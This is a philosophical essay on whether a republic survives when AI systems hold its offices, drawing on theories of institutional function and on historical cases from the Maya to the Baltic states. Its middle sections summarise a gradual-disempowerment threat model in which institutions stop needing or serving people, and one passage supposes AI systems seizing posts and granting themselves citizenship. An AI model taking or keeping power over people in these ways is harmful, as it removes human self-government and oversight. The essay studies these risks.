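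A defender can avoid this result by requiring that recognition respond to the facts, so that people would notice if someone replaced their tradition. This improves the view, but it makes persistence depend partly on what the generations have handed down, not only on how the members see it. It also requires that people be able to check, which at Stage 3 would be possible only if some of them could still read the old records without relying on AI systems to choose which ones they saw.

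## Whether an institution stays the same when it no longer needs people

A court can keep its name, building and procedure for decades while the work inside it changes, and the people of the republic might go on calling it their court without noticing the change. This is a problem for both the role view and the recognition view. If a republic persists because its roles continue, defenders of the role view have to explain what makes a role the same after an AI system takes it over. The law usually settles whether the position is the same, but philosophers disagree about what a function is, and so about when an institution has lost its function.

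### What a court is for

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) identified a part's function with its contribution to something a larger system can do. For example, a republic can keep the peace because its police can find offenders, its courts can decide cases and its bailiffs can enforce the decisions. On this account, a court's function is to decide cases. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that such an analysis mainly explains what a system can do now, not why its parts are there. A court that opened yesterday can therefore have the same function as one that opened in 1800.

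Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions made a thing's history central to explaining its function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea. For Wright, the function of a thing is X exactly if the thing is there because it does X, and its doing X is a result of its being there. A heart circulates blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, so circulation is the function and the sound is a side effect. A court settles disputes and also gives lawyers somewhere to meet, but societies keep courts because courts settle disputes. Philosophers call such accounts *etiological*, from the Greek word for a cause.

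Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The functions of institutions*, also quote a more detailed definition by Ruth Millikan. An item has the *proper function* of doing something if it was copied from earlier items that did it and exists partly because they did. An item that isn't a copy shares the function of the device that produced it, if the device normally performs that function by producing items of that sort. An AI judge could qualify either way. The republic might have modelled it on human judges because they settled disputes well, or the legislature might have created it as a new means of settling them.

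Millikan (2021) distinguishes proper functions from "Cummins functions". One difference is that something can have a proper function and fail to perform it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a court that never hears cases still has the function of hearing them.

Seumas Miller looks instead at what the people doing the work are trying to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, an institution serves a *collective end*, which each participant has but none can achieve alone. When an army fights a battle, the mortar crew destroys the enemy's guns, the pilots provide cover and the infantry takes the ground, all to defeat the enemy. In a court, the judge, clerk and bailiff would share the end of seeing justice done. Participants need not always have this end consciously in mind. Miller adds that an institution's ends ought to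 be *collective goods*, such as health or security, which meet people's needs and which they may have a right to.

Hindriks and Guala combine history with values but keep them apart. They explain why institutions last by the benefits of cooperation, and they illustrate this with two drivers, Ann and Bob, who often meet at a crossroads. The one who goes while the other waits gets a payoff of 3, and the one who waits gets 2. Suppose they install a traffic light and each sees green half the time. If both obey it, each can expect

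½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5

Neither driver can do better by ignoring the light while the other obeys it, so the rule is in *equilibrium* and drivers keep following it. The benefit drivers get from the rule is the institution's *etiological* function. An institution may also have a *teleological* function, to secure a value such as fairness. Hindriks and Guala deny that such values define an institution, so a court could be thoroughly unjust and still be a court.

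### A busy court that has stopped serving people

Suppose the republic's AI court decides 10,000 cases a year at Stage 3, each within a day, and AI bailiffs enforce every order. In the first year, residents bring 9,000 of the cases, over rents, injuries and divorces. Fifty years later they bring 100, and the other 9,900 are disputes between AI-run companies over electricity and computing time. The law has become so complicated that hardly any resident can follow a judgment. The table applies each account to the court.

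| Account | First year | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Cummins** | Same function | Same function in the economy, but almost none in the residents' life together |
| **Wright and Millikan** | Same function | Either a neglected function or a new one, depending on how much history counts |
| **Hindriks and Guala** | Same function | Same function if the companies' benefits count, though the court may no longer secure fairness for residents |
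| **Miller** | Same function if the AI officials share the court's end | The court no longer provides the good that justified it |

On Cummins's account, the answer depends on which larger system we choose. The court contributes as much as ever to the ability of the republic's companies to trade, but very little to the ability of a million people to live together peacefully. Defenders of the role view will choose a system of roles and defenders of the member view will choose the people, so this account can't settle their disagreement.

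On the historical accounts, the court's function depends on why it still exists. In its early years, it exists because earlier courts settled people's disputes, so if it stops settling them, it is failing at its function, as a diseased heart does. But after fifty years, the republic may be renewing the court's budget only because the companies need it. If recent history determines function, the court has acquired a new one, which it performs very well. Hindriks and Guala give a similar example about churches. A dictionary may define a church by worship, yet sociologists might find that churches last because they hold communities together.

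Hindriks and Guala's own account raises the question of whose benefits count. If driverless cars replaced Ann and Bob at the crossroads and the pedestrian signal never turned green, the cars would still avoid collisions, so the rule would remain in equilibrium, but no pedestrian could cross. Hindriks and Guala accept that an institution can produce cooperative benefits while sharing them very unequally, as unfair gender norms might. But women take part in those norms and may have reasons to comply with them once they are in place, whereas the residents now take almost no part in the court's business. If residents own the AI companies, the court still benefits people indirectly. If the companies in effect own themselves, we have to decide whether a machine can benefit from anything.

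Miller's theory counts most strongly against the court because it covers what an institution ought to provide as well as what it does. The Stanford entry notes that a corrupt police force might in practice exist to enrich its officers, but that this would not be a legitimate function. A court that serves only companies likewise no longer performs its legitimate function, however efficient it is.

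His requirement of shared ends is harder to defend. Hindriks and Guala object that a university is still a university even if its professors care only about prestige, and a couple is still married even if they married only for the tax benefits. Similarly, a bailiff who works only for the wages is still a bailiff. It would be unfair to require AI officials to be devoted to justice when many human officials are not.

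### The same court, or still a court

In *Institutions and Functions*, published a year later, Guala and Hindriks (2020) ask how far an institution can change before it becomes something else. They call this "Caligula's problem" after the Roman emperor who, according to Suetonius, promised to make his horse a consul. They distinguish a particular institution, such as marriage under Dutch law, from a type, such as marriage in general. A particular institution consists of rules that people are motivated to follow, and a type consists of all the rules that solve a similar cluster of problems.

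Guala and Hindriks give the role view some of its best support. They write that institutions "are made of rules, not people", and conclude that an institution can remain the same even if all its members are replaced at once. They exclude the horse because a senate of horses could not do what senates do, and this also supports the role view, since an AI judge might decide cases very well. But the changes of membership they accept, such as opening marriage to same-sex couples, all involve humans, so extending their conclusion to AI requires a further argument.

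A type of institution can also survive losing some of its functions. Guala and Hindriks allow an institution to count as a marriage even if it solves only two of the three problems that marriages typically solve. Courts settle private disputes, punish crimes and protect people from officials, so a court that no longer handled divorces would still be a court. One that did nothing for residents might be closer to a commercial arbitration service. Guala and Hindriks accept that such boundaries are fuzzy and would decide borderline cases by which classification helps us explain and predict more.

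Even if the institution stopped being a court, it might still be the same institution. The Mercers' Company of London began as a guild of cloth merchants and is now mainly a charitable body, but few people would say that a new company replaced the old one. An institution can therefore lose its function and become a different kind of institution without ending.

This helps the role view only if an institution's continuity is enough. At Stage 3 the republic still has 500,000 posts, each with an unbroken line of succession. But if a role includes its function as well as its position, some of those posts may no longer be the same roles. A defender of the role view can reply that only positions matter. The republic would then persist even if all its offices had stopped doing their original work, which makes persistence very easy to achieve.

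### How institutions could stop needing people

The fifty-year change in the court might happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need them. The paper uses *alignment* to mean how well a system, whether a computer program or a government, satisfies what humans want.

People keep institutions aligned *explicitly* when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. Institutions also stay aligned *implicitly* because they rely on human labour and thought. A government that impoverishes its taxpayers loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on their neighbours. These pressures are easy to overlook because every society has had them.

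According to the paper, US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP, a share it describes as remarkably stable for over a century. Businesses therefore have good reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, that 60% no longer goes to workers, and people could keep spending only if they owned enough capital or received payments from the state. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

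States would change for similar reasons. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less need for educated and productive citizens. The paper compares it to a *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give its people less attention. AI police and soldiers would not refuse orders out of sympathy for a crowd, and AI officials would not use the discretion that human officials use when they apply a rule.

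The explicit controls weaken as well. Strikes have little force if employers can replace the strikers with software, as do boycotts if consumers account for a small part of spending. Elections may continue, but the winners increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. A state with enough surveillance could predict protests and stop them before they grow.

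Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. Suppose the republic taxes its AI companies and pays every resident a generous income. The residents can buy what they want again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Competition also adds pressure to hand decisions to AI, because firms and countries that insist on human decisions may fall behind those that don't. The paper concludes that these pressures reinforce one another and could leave humanity permanently without influence.

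The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less influence over what happens. Their culture might flourish while becoming marginal, which the paper suggests has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the economy stops supplying what humans need to survive. The republic at Stage 3 resembles the relative kind, since its people still live well, though that doesn't settle whether they have lost anything by it.

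The argument also gives a cause for the change that Wright's account would detect in the court. While the republic needed its residents' work, it had a reason to maintain a court that treated them tolerably. Once it no longer needs that work, its only reason to maintain a court may be to settle the companies' disputes. The paper does not claim that such an institution has ended. Its concern is that systems "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation", and they could do so while remaining the same systems.

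The strength of the argument depends on whether explicit control can last without implicit control. Retired people no longer work, yet governments court their votes. Norway has received large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Both examples suggest that voting can protect people whom the state doesn't need economically. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and pay taxes. No country has yet been in a situation where almost nobody's work is necessary, so the examples weaken the argument but don't refute it.

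### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe technology acting on a society that hardly reacts. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they believe is happening or will happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organize against it while they are still employed.

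Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811–1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters smashed threshing machines, and union action over AI in the creative industries. The workers threatened by AI today include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were. Some people might defend AI because they depend on it for income or their closest companionship, while others might rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom. Conflict between these groups could change how a country uses AI.

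Jedlička doubts that the whole world would follow one path to permanent disempowerment, because countries would respond differently. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and social insurance might soften the effects of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party could control AI deployment more tightly than American governments do. He proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

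*Gradual Disempowerment* had already considered whether people would notice and resist. It argues that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while better surveillance and automated security forces could make protest harder. Jedlička is right that the paper says little about how a rebellion might unfold, but it does say that intervention is still possible, and it discusses taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and stronger democratic institutions.

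Jedlička's historical cases are less reassuring than they seem. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes succeed when an employer needs the strikers, and under the gradual argument employers will stop needing them. Resistance would therefore have its best chance at Stage 1 of the republic, when people still hold all the posts, and a much worse chance at Stage 3. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

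So his criticism applies mainly to the prediction that societies will drift smoothly into disempowerment, and much less to the claim that institutions that stopped needing people would lose an important reason to serve them. A court that no longer needed anybody could neglect the residents whether it reached that point smoothly or after a failed revolt.

### A crown that kept its title

Britain's monarchy shows how an office can continue after others have taken over its work. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided government into *dignified* parts, which win the people's reverence, and *efficient* parts, which govern. Queen Victoria belonged to the dignified part, while the efficient part was the cabinet, a committee of ministers who needed Parliament's support.

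Victoria was still queen. Ministers governed in her name, and bills became law with her assent, which no monarch had refused since 1708. But Bagehot thought she would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. In his view, a wise monarch still had the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He described the result as a republic that had "insinuated itself beneath the folds of a Monarchy".

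The crown remained useful. Bagehot believed that most people found a royal family easier to understand than a cabinet, and that their loyalty to the Queen helped the real government to rule. On Cummins's account, the monarchy had acquired a new function, making people willing to obey. On Wright's account, it had that function if that was why the country kept it. Yet people still regarded it as the same monarchy that had once governed directly, and the unbroken succession gave them a good reason to.

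Someone can also perform a function without holding the official position. The Stanford entry gives the hypothetical example of a skilled surgeon who transplants hearts in a country where transplants are illegal. This is the reverse of Victoria's case, in which the position remained but had lost most of its former function.

At Stage 2 of the republic, ministers who approve whatever their AI advisers recommend would be in Victoria's situation. So would voters, if elections still took place but no longer affected what the government did. The republic's million citizens would then be its dignified part, and its efficient part would consist entirely of AI. Its offices could still remain the same offices, as the monarchy did.

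The monarchy's work, however, passed to ministers who belonged to the same society and answered to an elected House of Commons, even though most adults could not yet vote for it. The British still governed Britain. If the work passes to AI systems that are not members of the republic, its people stop governing it, even if each office keeps its title. Bagehot's example is therefore much better support for the claim that a single institution can persist than for the claim that a self-governing people can.

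### How to tell whether an institution still needs people

Counts of AI users don't measure how much of an institution's work has moved to AI, because a judge who asks software for a timeline of the case counts the same as one who lets it decide. Most of the American federal judges who answered the 2025 survey had used an AI tool in their work, but only about two had used one to make decisions.

The share of the work that AI does is more informative, but it can also mislead. Suppose AI writes nine-tenths of a company's software, but a human engineer must approve every change. The engineers keep their positions, and the company can't release anything without them. The tenth that people write may also include the parts everything else depends on.

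A better test of whether an institution still needs people is to ask what would stop if they withdrew. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measures that come closer to this than counts of users do, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and their role in courts and lawmaking. For the republic's court, we could ask how many cases it would decide in a month without human staff. At Stage 1 it would decide none, even though AI does 90% of the work, because a human judge has to sign each ruling.

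## Cases from history and law where people and institutions came apart

No country has yet handed its government posts to machines, but people and institutions have been separated in other ways. Rulers have disappeared while farmers kept planting, and foreigners have taken nearly every high office in a country without replacing its population. Historians and courts then had to judge whether the society still existed, sometimes because land, money or a prison sentence depended on the answer.

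### The Maya without their kings

In the eighth century AD, kings in many cities of the southern Maya lowlands, mostly in what is now northern Guatemala, put up dated stone monuments. Nineteen cities erected one in 790, twelve in 810 and three in 830. The last monument with a full calendar inscription dates from 889. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, reports that temple building, luxury crafts and the Classic systems of writing and dating also stopped, and that the elite class connected with them ceased to exist.

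Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society that collapses has fewer specialized occupations, weaker central control and less trade than it had a few decades earlier. He also wrote that civilization "exists because of [complexity], and disappears when complexity does". On this definition, people who lost their kings, scribes and architects would have lost their civilization even if they had all survived. Tainter's definition is close to the role view. The republic would not have collapsed at Stage 3, because all 500,000 posts still exist and are as specialized as before.

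The Maya are not a clear example of a people who stayed while their institutions disappeared, because many of them died or left. Tainter cites one estimate that the population fell from 3,000,000 to 450,000 in 75 years, and another that the lowlands lost a million people in a century. *The Terminal Classic in the Maya Lowlands* (Demarest, Rice and Rice, 2004) reports later estimates of a peak between 2.6 and 3.4 million around 800 and less than about a million by 1000. Even the peak is uncertain, since researchers using aerial laser scans have more recently suggested that the lowlands as a whole may have held more than 16 million people, according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Research Suggests Maya Population May Have Topped 16 Million*.

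In some places, though, people clearly outlasted their political institutions. At Barton Ramie in Belize, archaeologists found 65 rural mounds with signs of occupation between 700 and 950. The nearby political centre fell around 830, yet 62 of the mounds show occupation afterwards. Radiocarbon dates fit this pattern, dropping sharply after the middle of the eighth century for elite remains but not for commoners' remains, although Tainter warns that the commoner sample is small. *Why the idea that the Maya civilization ‘collapsed’ is wrong* (Learn, 2024) likewise describes Maya who persisted in the countryside long after the big cities had failed.

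The survivors at Tikal, once among the largest of these cities, are a strange case for the recognition view. One or two thousand people lived on in its vaulted stone buildings, threw their rubbish down the stairways and did not rebuild what collapsed. They also put as many as 40% of the city's monuments back up, some in the wrong places and some upside down. They evidently felt that the monuments were theirs to look after, but they no longer had the knowledge needed to make them. If only well-informed recognition counts, part of the tradition had already gone.

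Other archaeologists reject the idea that Maya civilization ended. *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience, Ecological Vulnerability* (McAnany and Yoffee 2010) introduces a collection of essays written partly in answer to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse*. McAnany and Yoffee prefer to speak of resilience, meaning a system's ability to absorb a disturbance and keep its basic structure and functions. They argue that governments can fall quickly while family structures and beliefs change much more slowly, and that a whole social order and its people rarely end together.

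Demarest and colleagues make the same point using a distinction from the archaeologist George Cowgill. A state is a political organization, and Cowgill would call its breakup fragmentation. A civilization is a great cultural tradition, so it collapses only if the tradition ends. By that standard Maya civilization did not collapse, and Demarest and colleagues report that some scholars and Maya activists find the claim that it did offensive. According to the Archaeological Institute of America, there are over eight million living Maya speakers. Descent can also be traced, since the ancient people sampled in *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* cluster genetically with present-day Maya. But that shows only that the later people are related to the earlier ones. The member view depends on this relation, while on the other views it could be true without changing the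 conclusion.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because they mostly use the word "civilization" for different things. Tainter knew that Maya people lived on, and *The Great Maya Droughts in Cultural Context* agrees that the line of kings ended, though it concludes that the civilization survived. Demarest, in *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén*, describes the end of the lowland city-states as the end of one form of a longer tradition. Part of what remains open is whether the role of king ended too. Arnauld (2021) writes that the kings fell in these decades and that kingship possibly fell with them. There were vacant thrones that someone might have claimed only if kingship itself survived.

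The survival of the Maya favours the member view, with two reservations. Maya people in Yucatán, Belize and Guatemala went on to build large new kingdoms, so they did not spend a thousand years without political offices. Maya farmers also fed themselves and had supported the kings who disappeared, whereas the humans at Stage 3 depend on the AI systems that hold their former posts.

### The Crow after the buffalo

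The Crow lived by hunting buffalo in what is now southern Montana and northern Wyoming, and they fought other tribes to protect their hunting grounds. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under pressure from the United States, they gave up this life and settled on a reservation. Their chief Plenty Coups told his story to the writer Frank Linderman in 1927. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". The Christian Century's *Radical Hope* recounts that he talked freely about the years before the mid-1880s but had nothing to say about the forty that followed.

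The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around those words. Charles Taylor explains in a review for The New York Review of Books that Lear asks what would have to be true for them to be literally correct, rather than taking them as an old man's sadness.

Lear's answer starts with how a Crow warrior won honour. In front of the enemy, the warrior planted a stick in the ground to mark a line he would defend to the death. Lear points out that the Crow moved with the herds and had no fixed borders, so they had to make their enemies recognize a border wherever they happened to be. Planting the stick did this, and it was one way of "counting coups", the practice the chief was named after. Once the tribes no longer fought, a man could still push a stick into the soil, but he would not be counting coups, because that act no longer existed.

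Lear compares two ways of failing to get a buffalo burger. In the first, a customer orders one and is told that the last buffalo is dead. In the second, restaurants no longer exist and nobody knows what "ordering" would be, so a person can't even ask for one. *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* objects that Lear wavers between the two, sometimes describing a way of life that has become impossible and sometimes one that no longer makes sense.

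The Crow lost the role of warrior because it was abolished, while the republic's people lose their roles to AI. A role that has been transferred keeps its meaning for those who watch others perform it. A retired judge at Stage 3 can say exactly what passing a sentence is, because the courts still pass sentences every day, even though the law no longer lets her do it. It is harder to say how long that meaning would last, since a child born a century into Stage 3 could know what judges do and still find it absurd that a human might want to become one.

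Taylor's comparison of modern and Crow roles makes the survival of family life less reassuring. A violinist who could never perform again would lose what she most cared about, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner, because modern roles are only loosely connected. Crow roles were closely connected through war, which gave children of both sexes their names and filled people's prayers, and women danced with their husbands' trophies. Taylor asks what it meant to be a father without a warrior's skills to hand on. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." The wider version of the participation view counts everyone at Stage 3 as taking part because they are still parents and neighbours, but the Crow case shows that such roles can survive in name and lose much of their content when the roles around them disappear.

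Even so, the Crow did a great deal after the point at which, in Plenty Coups's words, "nothing happened." As a boy he had a dream, which the tribe took to mean that their way of life would end and that they might survive if they learned from others, as the chickadee does by watching and listening. Later he led them into farming and into an alliance with the United States against rival tribes. He urged young people to go to university so that white people could not use what they knew to oppress the Crow. In the early twentieth century he led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, by contrast, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government at all.

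Taylor writes that many of the Crow survived but their culture is gone, and also that they invented a new way of life in continuity with the old one. Both can be true if the culture that ended was a set of activities and the continuity was in the people who had carried them out. On the recognition view the Crow persisted, though recognition required them to decide what courage or being a chief could mean without war. They found the answer in a dream and a bird that their tradition already took seriously.

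### England under new lords

England after 1066 is the closest historical match to Stage 3, because the offices and most of the people stayed while new people took over the offices. William, Duke of Normandy, defeated the English at Hastings, where King Harold died, and had himself crowned. Twenty years later his officials surveyed the country and recorded the results in Domesday Book.

By 1086, four or five thousand English landholders, known as thegns, had lost most of their estates. Fewer than two hundred major lay barons, nearly all from Normandy and its neighbours, had replaced them and held roughly half the land by value. The king had about a sixth and the Church about a quarter. Only two Englishmen, Thurkill of Arden and Colswein of Lincoln, still held large estates directly from the king. The Church's leadership changed more slowly, but by the end of the century no English diocese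 had an English bishop.

Below this level the population changed little. Domesday Book records about 269,000 people, nearly all heads of households, which suggests a total population of 1.5 to 2 million.

| People counted in Domesday Book | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Villagers with a holding of land, who usually owed work to a lord** | 109,000 | 41% |
| **Smallholders and cottagers** | Nearly 90,000 | 33% |
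| **Free men and other freer tenants** | 37,000 | 14% |
| **Slaves** | 28,000 | 10% |

After the Norman Conquest, settlers from the Continent probably made up no more than one or two percent of England's population. The general continuity did not extend to the north, where William's army burned crops and villages in the winter of 1069–70. Domesday Book still listed much of Yorkshire as waste sixteen years later.

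William had political reasons to keep the institutions going. He claimed to be the lawful heir of King Edward, who had died in January 1066, and his clerks generally treated Harold as an earl who had never properly been king. They compared each estate in 1086 with how it had been in Edward's time. A Norman lord often received the lands of a particular English predecessor, whom the survey calls his *antecessor*, and claimed that person's rights. Sheriffs still ran the shires, and the shire courts still met. This resembles the AI judge in the role view, who inherits a human judge's unfinished cases.

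Few people think England ended with the Norman Conquest in 1066. The case can't decide between the role view and the member view, because both the offices and the people continued. It does count against a broad version of the participation view. If a society ended whenever its own people lost control of its government, England would have ended then.

Aristotle would have found the Norman Conquest an easier case. Villagers in Yorkshire or Kent had no share in choosing the king before or after the Conquest, so a few people ruled in both periods and only the rulers' ancestry changed. The republic changes more than England did, because its whole adult population votes at Stage 2.

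The Normans also stopped being foreigners. They married English women, and their grandchildren grew up speaking English with nurses and servants. In the late 1170s Richard FitzNigel, the king's treasurer, wrote that the two peoples had mixed so thoroughly that among free men one could scarcely tell who was English and who was Norman. England had English rulers again without expelling anybody. The AI officeholders at Stage 3 could not become part of the people through marriage and birth, although the republic might come to regard them as its own in some other way.

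### Legal tests for a state

Historians can leave such questions open, but a government has to know which other governments to deal with. The best-known test comes from the Montevideo Convention, which American states signed in 1933. Its first article lists four qualifications for a state:

1. a permanent population
2. a defined territory
3. a government
4. the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

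The republic at Stage 3 seems to meet all four requirements. It has a million residents, and the convention doesn't require the government to consist of human beings, a condition nobody in 1933 had reason to include. The republic might have trouble with the fourth requirement, because other states would have to accept a treaty signed by an AI minister. In the reverse case, the republic fails the population requirement unless AI systems count as a population.

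These are tests for becoming a state, but lawyers are much slower to declare that an existing state has ended. Somalia had no effective national government for most of the two decades after 1991, yet it kept its seat at the United Nations. Tuvalu, a group of low-lying Pacific islands, amended its constitution in 2023 to declare that it will remain a state even if it loses its land to the sea. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the disappearance of one of a state's elements would not necessarily end its statehood.

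Each of these states still has its people, so the law supports the role view less than it seems to. Somalia lost its government, and Tuvalu may lose its territory. The judges were considering islanders who might have to live elsewhere, not a country whose ministries kept working after its people were gone. Lawyers also have a practical reason for being reluctant to say that a state has ended. If every civil war or flood ended a state, its treaties would lapse, its debts would be in doubt, and its neighbours could claim they were entering empty land.

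### The Baltic states, 1940 to 1991

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were a much harder test of the presumption of continuity. Soviet troops occupied all three in June 1940. In July the occupiers staged elections with a single approved list of candidates, and in August the Soviet Union annexed the countries at the request of the resulting parliaments. Soviet institutions governed them for most of the next half-century.

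The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. On 23 July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, condemned the destruction of their independence, and the United States kept dealing with diplomats their pre-war governments had appointed. Many other Western governments also refused to recognize the annexation in law, although some accepted in practice that the Soviet Union was in control. Ernst Jaakson ran Estonia's consulate in New York from 1965 and became its ambassador in Washington in 1991, after Estonia regained its independence.

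The governments that insisted the Estonian state still existed relied mainly on the argument that an illegal use of force can't give the conqueror a valid title. On this reasoning, a state can persist after losing almost all its offices, provided that someone took them unlawfully. A defender of the role view might argue instead that Jaakson's consulate kept the state in being, but the consulate was very little to base continuity on, since Estonia had no functioning parliament, courts or army of its own.

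The survival of their people helped the Baltic states keep their legal identity, but it wasn't enough by itself. Poles also survived after Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of their country in 1795, yet lawyers generally treat the Poland of 1918 as a new state. The Baltic population also changed under occupation. Soviet authorities deported around 200,000 people, the German occupiers and their local helpers murdered most of the region's Jews, and workers moved in from elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Ethnic Estonians made up about 88% of Estonia's population in 1934 and about 62% in 1989.

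Continuity had large practical consequences. The restored governments argued that they were not successors of the Soviet Union and so owed none of its debts. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to everyone who had held it in June 1940 and to their descendants. Most people who had settled there under Soviet rule had to apply for it, as did their children born in the country, and roughly three in ten residents were left without citizenship. Lithuania, which had fewer settlers, had offered citizenship to nearly all its permanent residents.

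Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all claimed to be the same states as before the war, but they set different rules for who was a citizen. Continuity therefore didn't determine who belonged, but it gave Estonia and Latvia a legal reason to start from the prewar list of citizens. Many of the people left off that list thought this was unjust.

To a lawyer, whether AI systems gained their posts lawfully may matter more than how many they gained. Suppose AI systems seized the republic's ruling posts and voted themselves citizenship, and people later regained power. The new government could argue, as Estonia did, that the lawful republic had existed all along and that its members were the old citizens and their descendants. That argument would fail if human voters had lawfully handed over the posts at Stage 2.

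### Citizenship by appointment in the Vatican

Vatican City mostly grants citizenship because of a person's office, whereas most countries count people as members before they hold office. Italy and the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, created the 44-hectare state by treaty in 1929. Under its 2011 citizenship law, the citizens are cardinals who live in the Vatican or in Rome, the Holy See's diplomats, and people who live in the Vatican because of their office or service there. A citizen's spouse or child may also receive citizenship, but being born in Vatican City doesn't give anyone a right to it.

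A Swiss Guard becomes a citizen of Vatican City when he takes up his duties and normally stops being one when he leaves. New recruits replace those who leave, so over a few decades nearly all the citizens change while the offices remain. The state also had no monarch between the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025 and the election of Leo XIV on 8 May, but nobody thought it had stopped existing.

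This real state fits the participation view, with a strong element of the role view. If the republic had such a law, its million people would have begun to lose their citizenship at Stage 2, as AI systems took over the producing posts.

Losing Vatican citizenship along with a job is bearable because everyone who loses it has another country. A guard who leaves goes back to Switzerland, and under the 1929 treaty, anyone who would otherwise have no nationality becomes Italian. The Vatican also gets its priests, food and next generation from outside, so it is a state but not a society in the traditional sense of a self-sufficient group that raises its own members. If a million people lost their citizenship along with their jobs, they would have no other country to return to.

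Vatican City comes closer than any other state to consisting only of its offices, and it has some of the world's strictest rules about who can hold them. Canon law reserves ordination for baptized men, and the pope must be a bishop. An AI system could not become pope unless the Church changed both its law and its understanding of ordination.

### Destroying a group whose members live

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin thought a nation could be destroyed while many of its people remained alive. He coined the word *genocide* in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), a study of the laws Germany and its allies imposed on conquered countries. He defined genocide as a coordinated plan to destroy "essential foundations of the life of national groups" in order to annihilate those groups. He described mass killing as one method, along with attacks on a group's political institutions, language, religion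 and economic life.

Lemkin distinguished two phases of genocide. The oppressor first destroys the national pattern of the oppressed group and then imposes its own, either on the people who remain or on the land after removing them. His political examples included Luxembourg and western Poland, where the Germans replaced local self-government with their own administration. In Lemkin's view, a Luxembourger could be losing his nation under such rule even if he kept his house and his health.

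States accepted a narrower idea. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers five kinds of act, when someone commits them with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- preventing births
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

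An early draft of the Genocide Convention also covered cultural genocide, such as banning a group's language or destroying its libraries. A committee of the UN General Assembly voted 25 to 16 to leave it out. Some of the governments that opposed it thought such matters belonged in human rights law, and some were trying to assimilate minorities of their own.

The fifth act is a remnant of the wider idea. Both the children taken and their parents may live long lives, but the group loses the people who would have continued it. This fits the version of the member view that rests on upbringing. It also raises a problem for that view at Stage 3, where nobody takes the children away but AI systems do most of the teaching.

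Courts had to decide how broadly to apply the narrower definition when they tried Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, for his part in the events at Srebrenica. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town, killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys, and drove out some 25,000 women, children and elderly people. Most of the community survived, but it had lost most of its men and no longer lived together.

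In 2001 the trial judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Krstić of genocide. They held that the crime requires an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically, so an attack on its culture or identity alone does not qualify. They knew that some legal opinion was moving toward a broader definition, and that Germany's constitutional court had recently accepted that genocide could include destroying a group as a social unit. But they kept to the older meaning, citing the principle that courts may not convict someone of an act that was not a crime when he committed it. They did accept that attacks on mosques and houses could be evidence of an intent to destroy the group physically.

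The judges nevertheless considered more than the number of dead at Srebrenica. They found that whoever killed the men and expelled everyone else must have known that the community could not re-establish itself there. By this reasoning, a group's physical survival depended on how its members were related, as husbands and wives or parents and children, as well as on how many were left.

The appeals chamber confirmed in 2004 that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica and that the law covers only physical or biological destruction. It reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, because the evidence did not show that he shared the intent, and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen disagreed about what the intent must be. He argued that the acts must be among those listed in the convention, but that the intent can be to destroy the often intangible bonds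 that hold the people together as a group.

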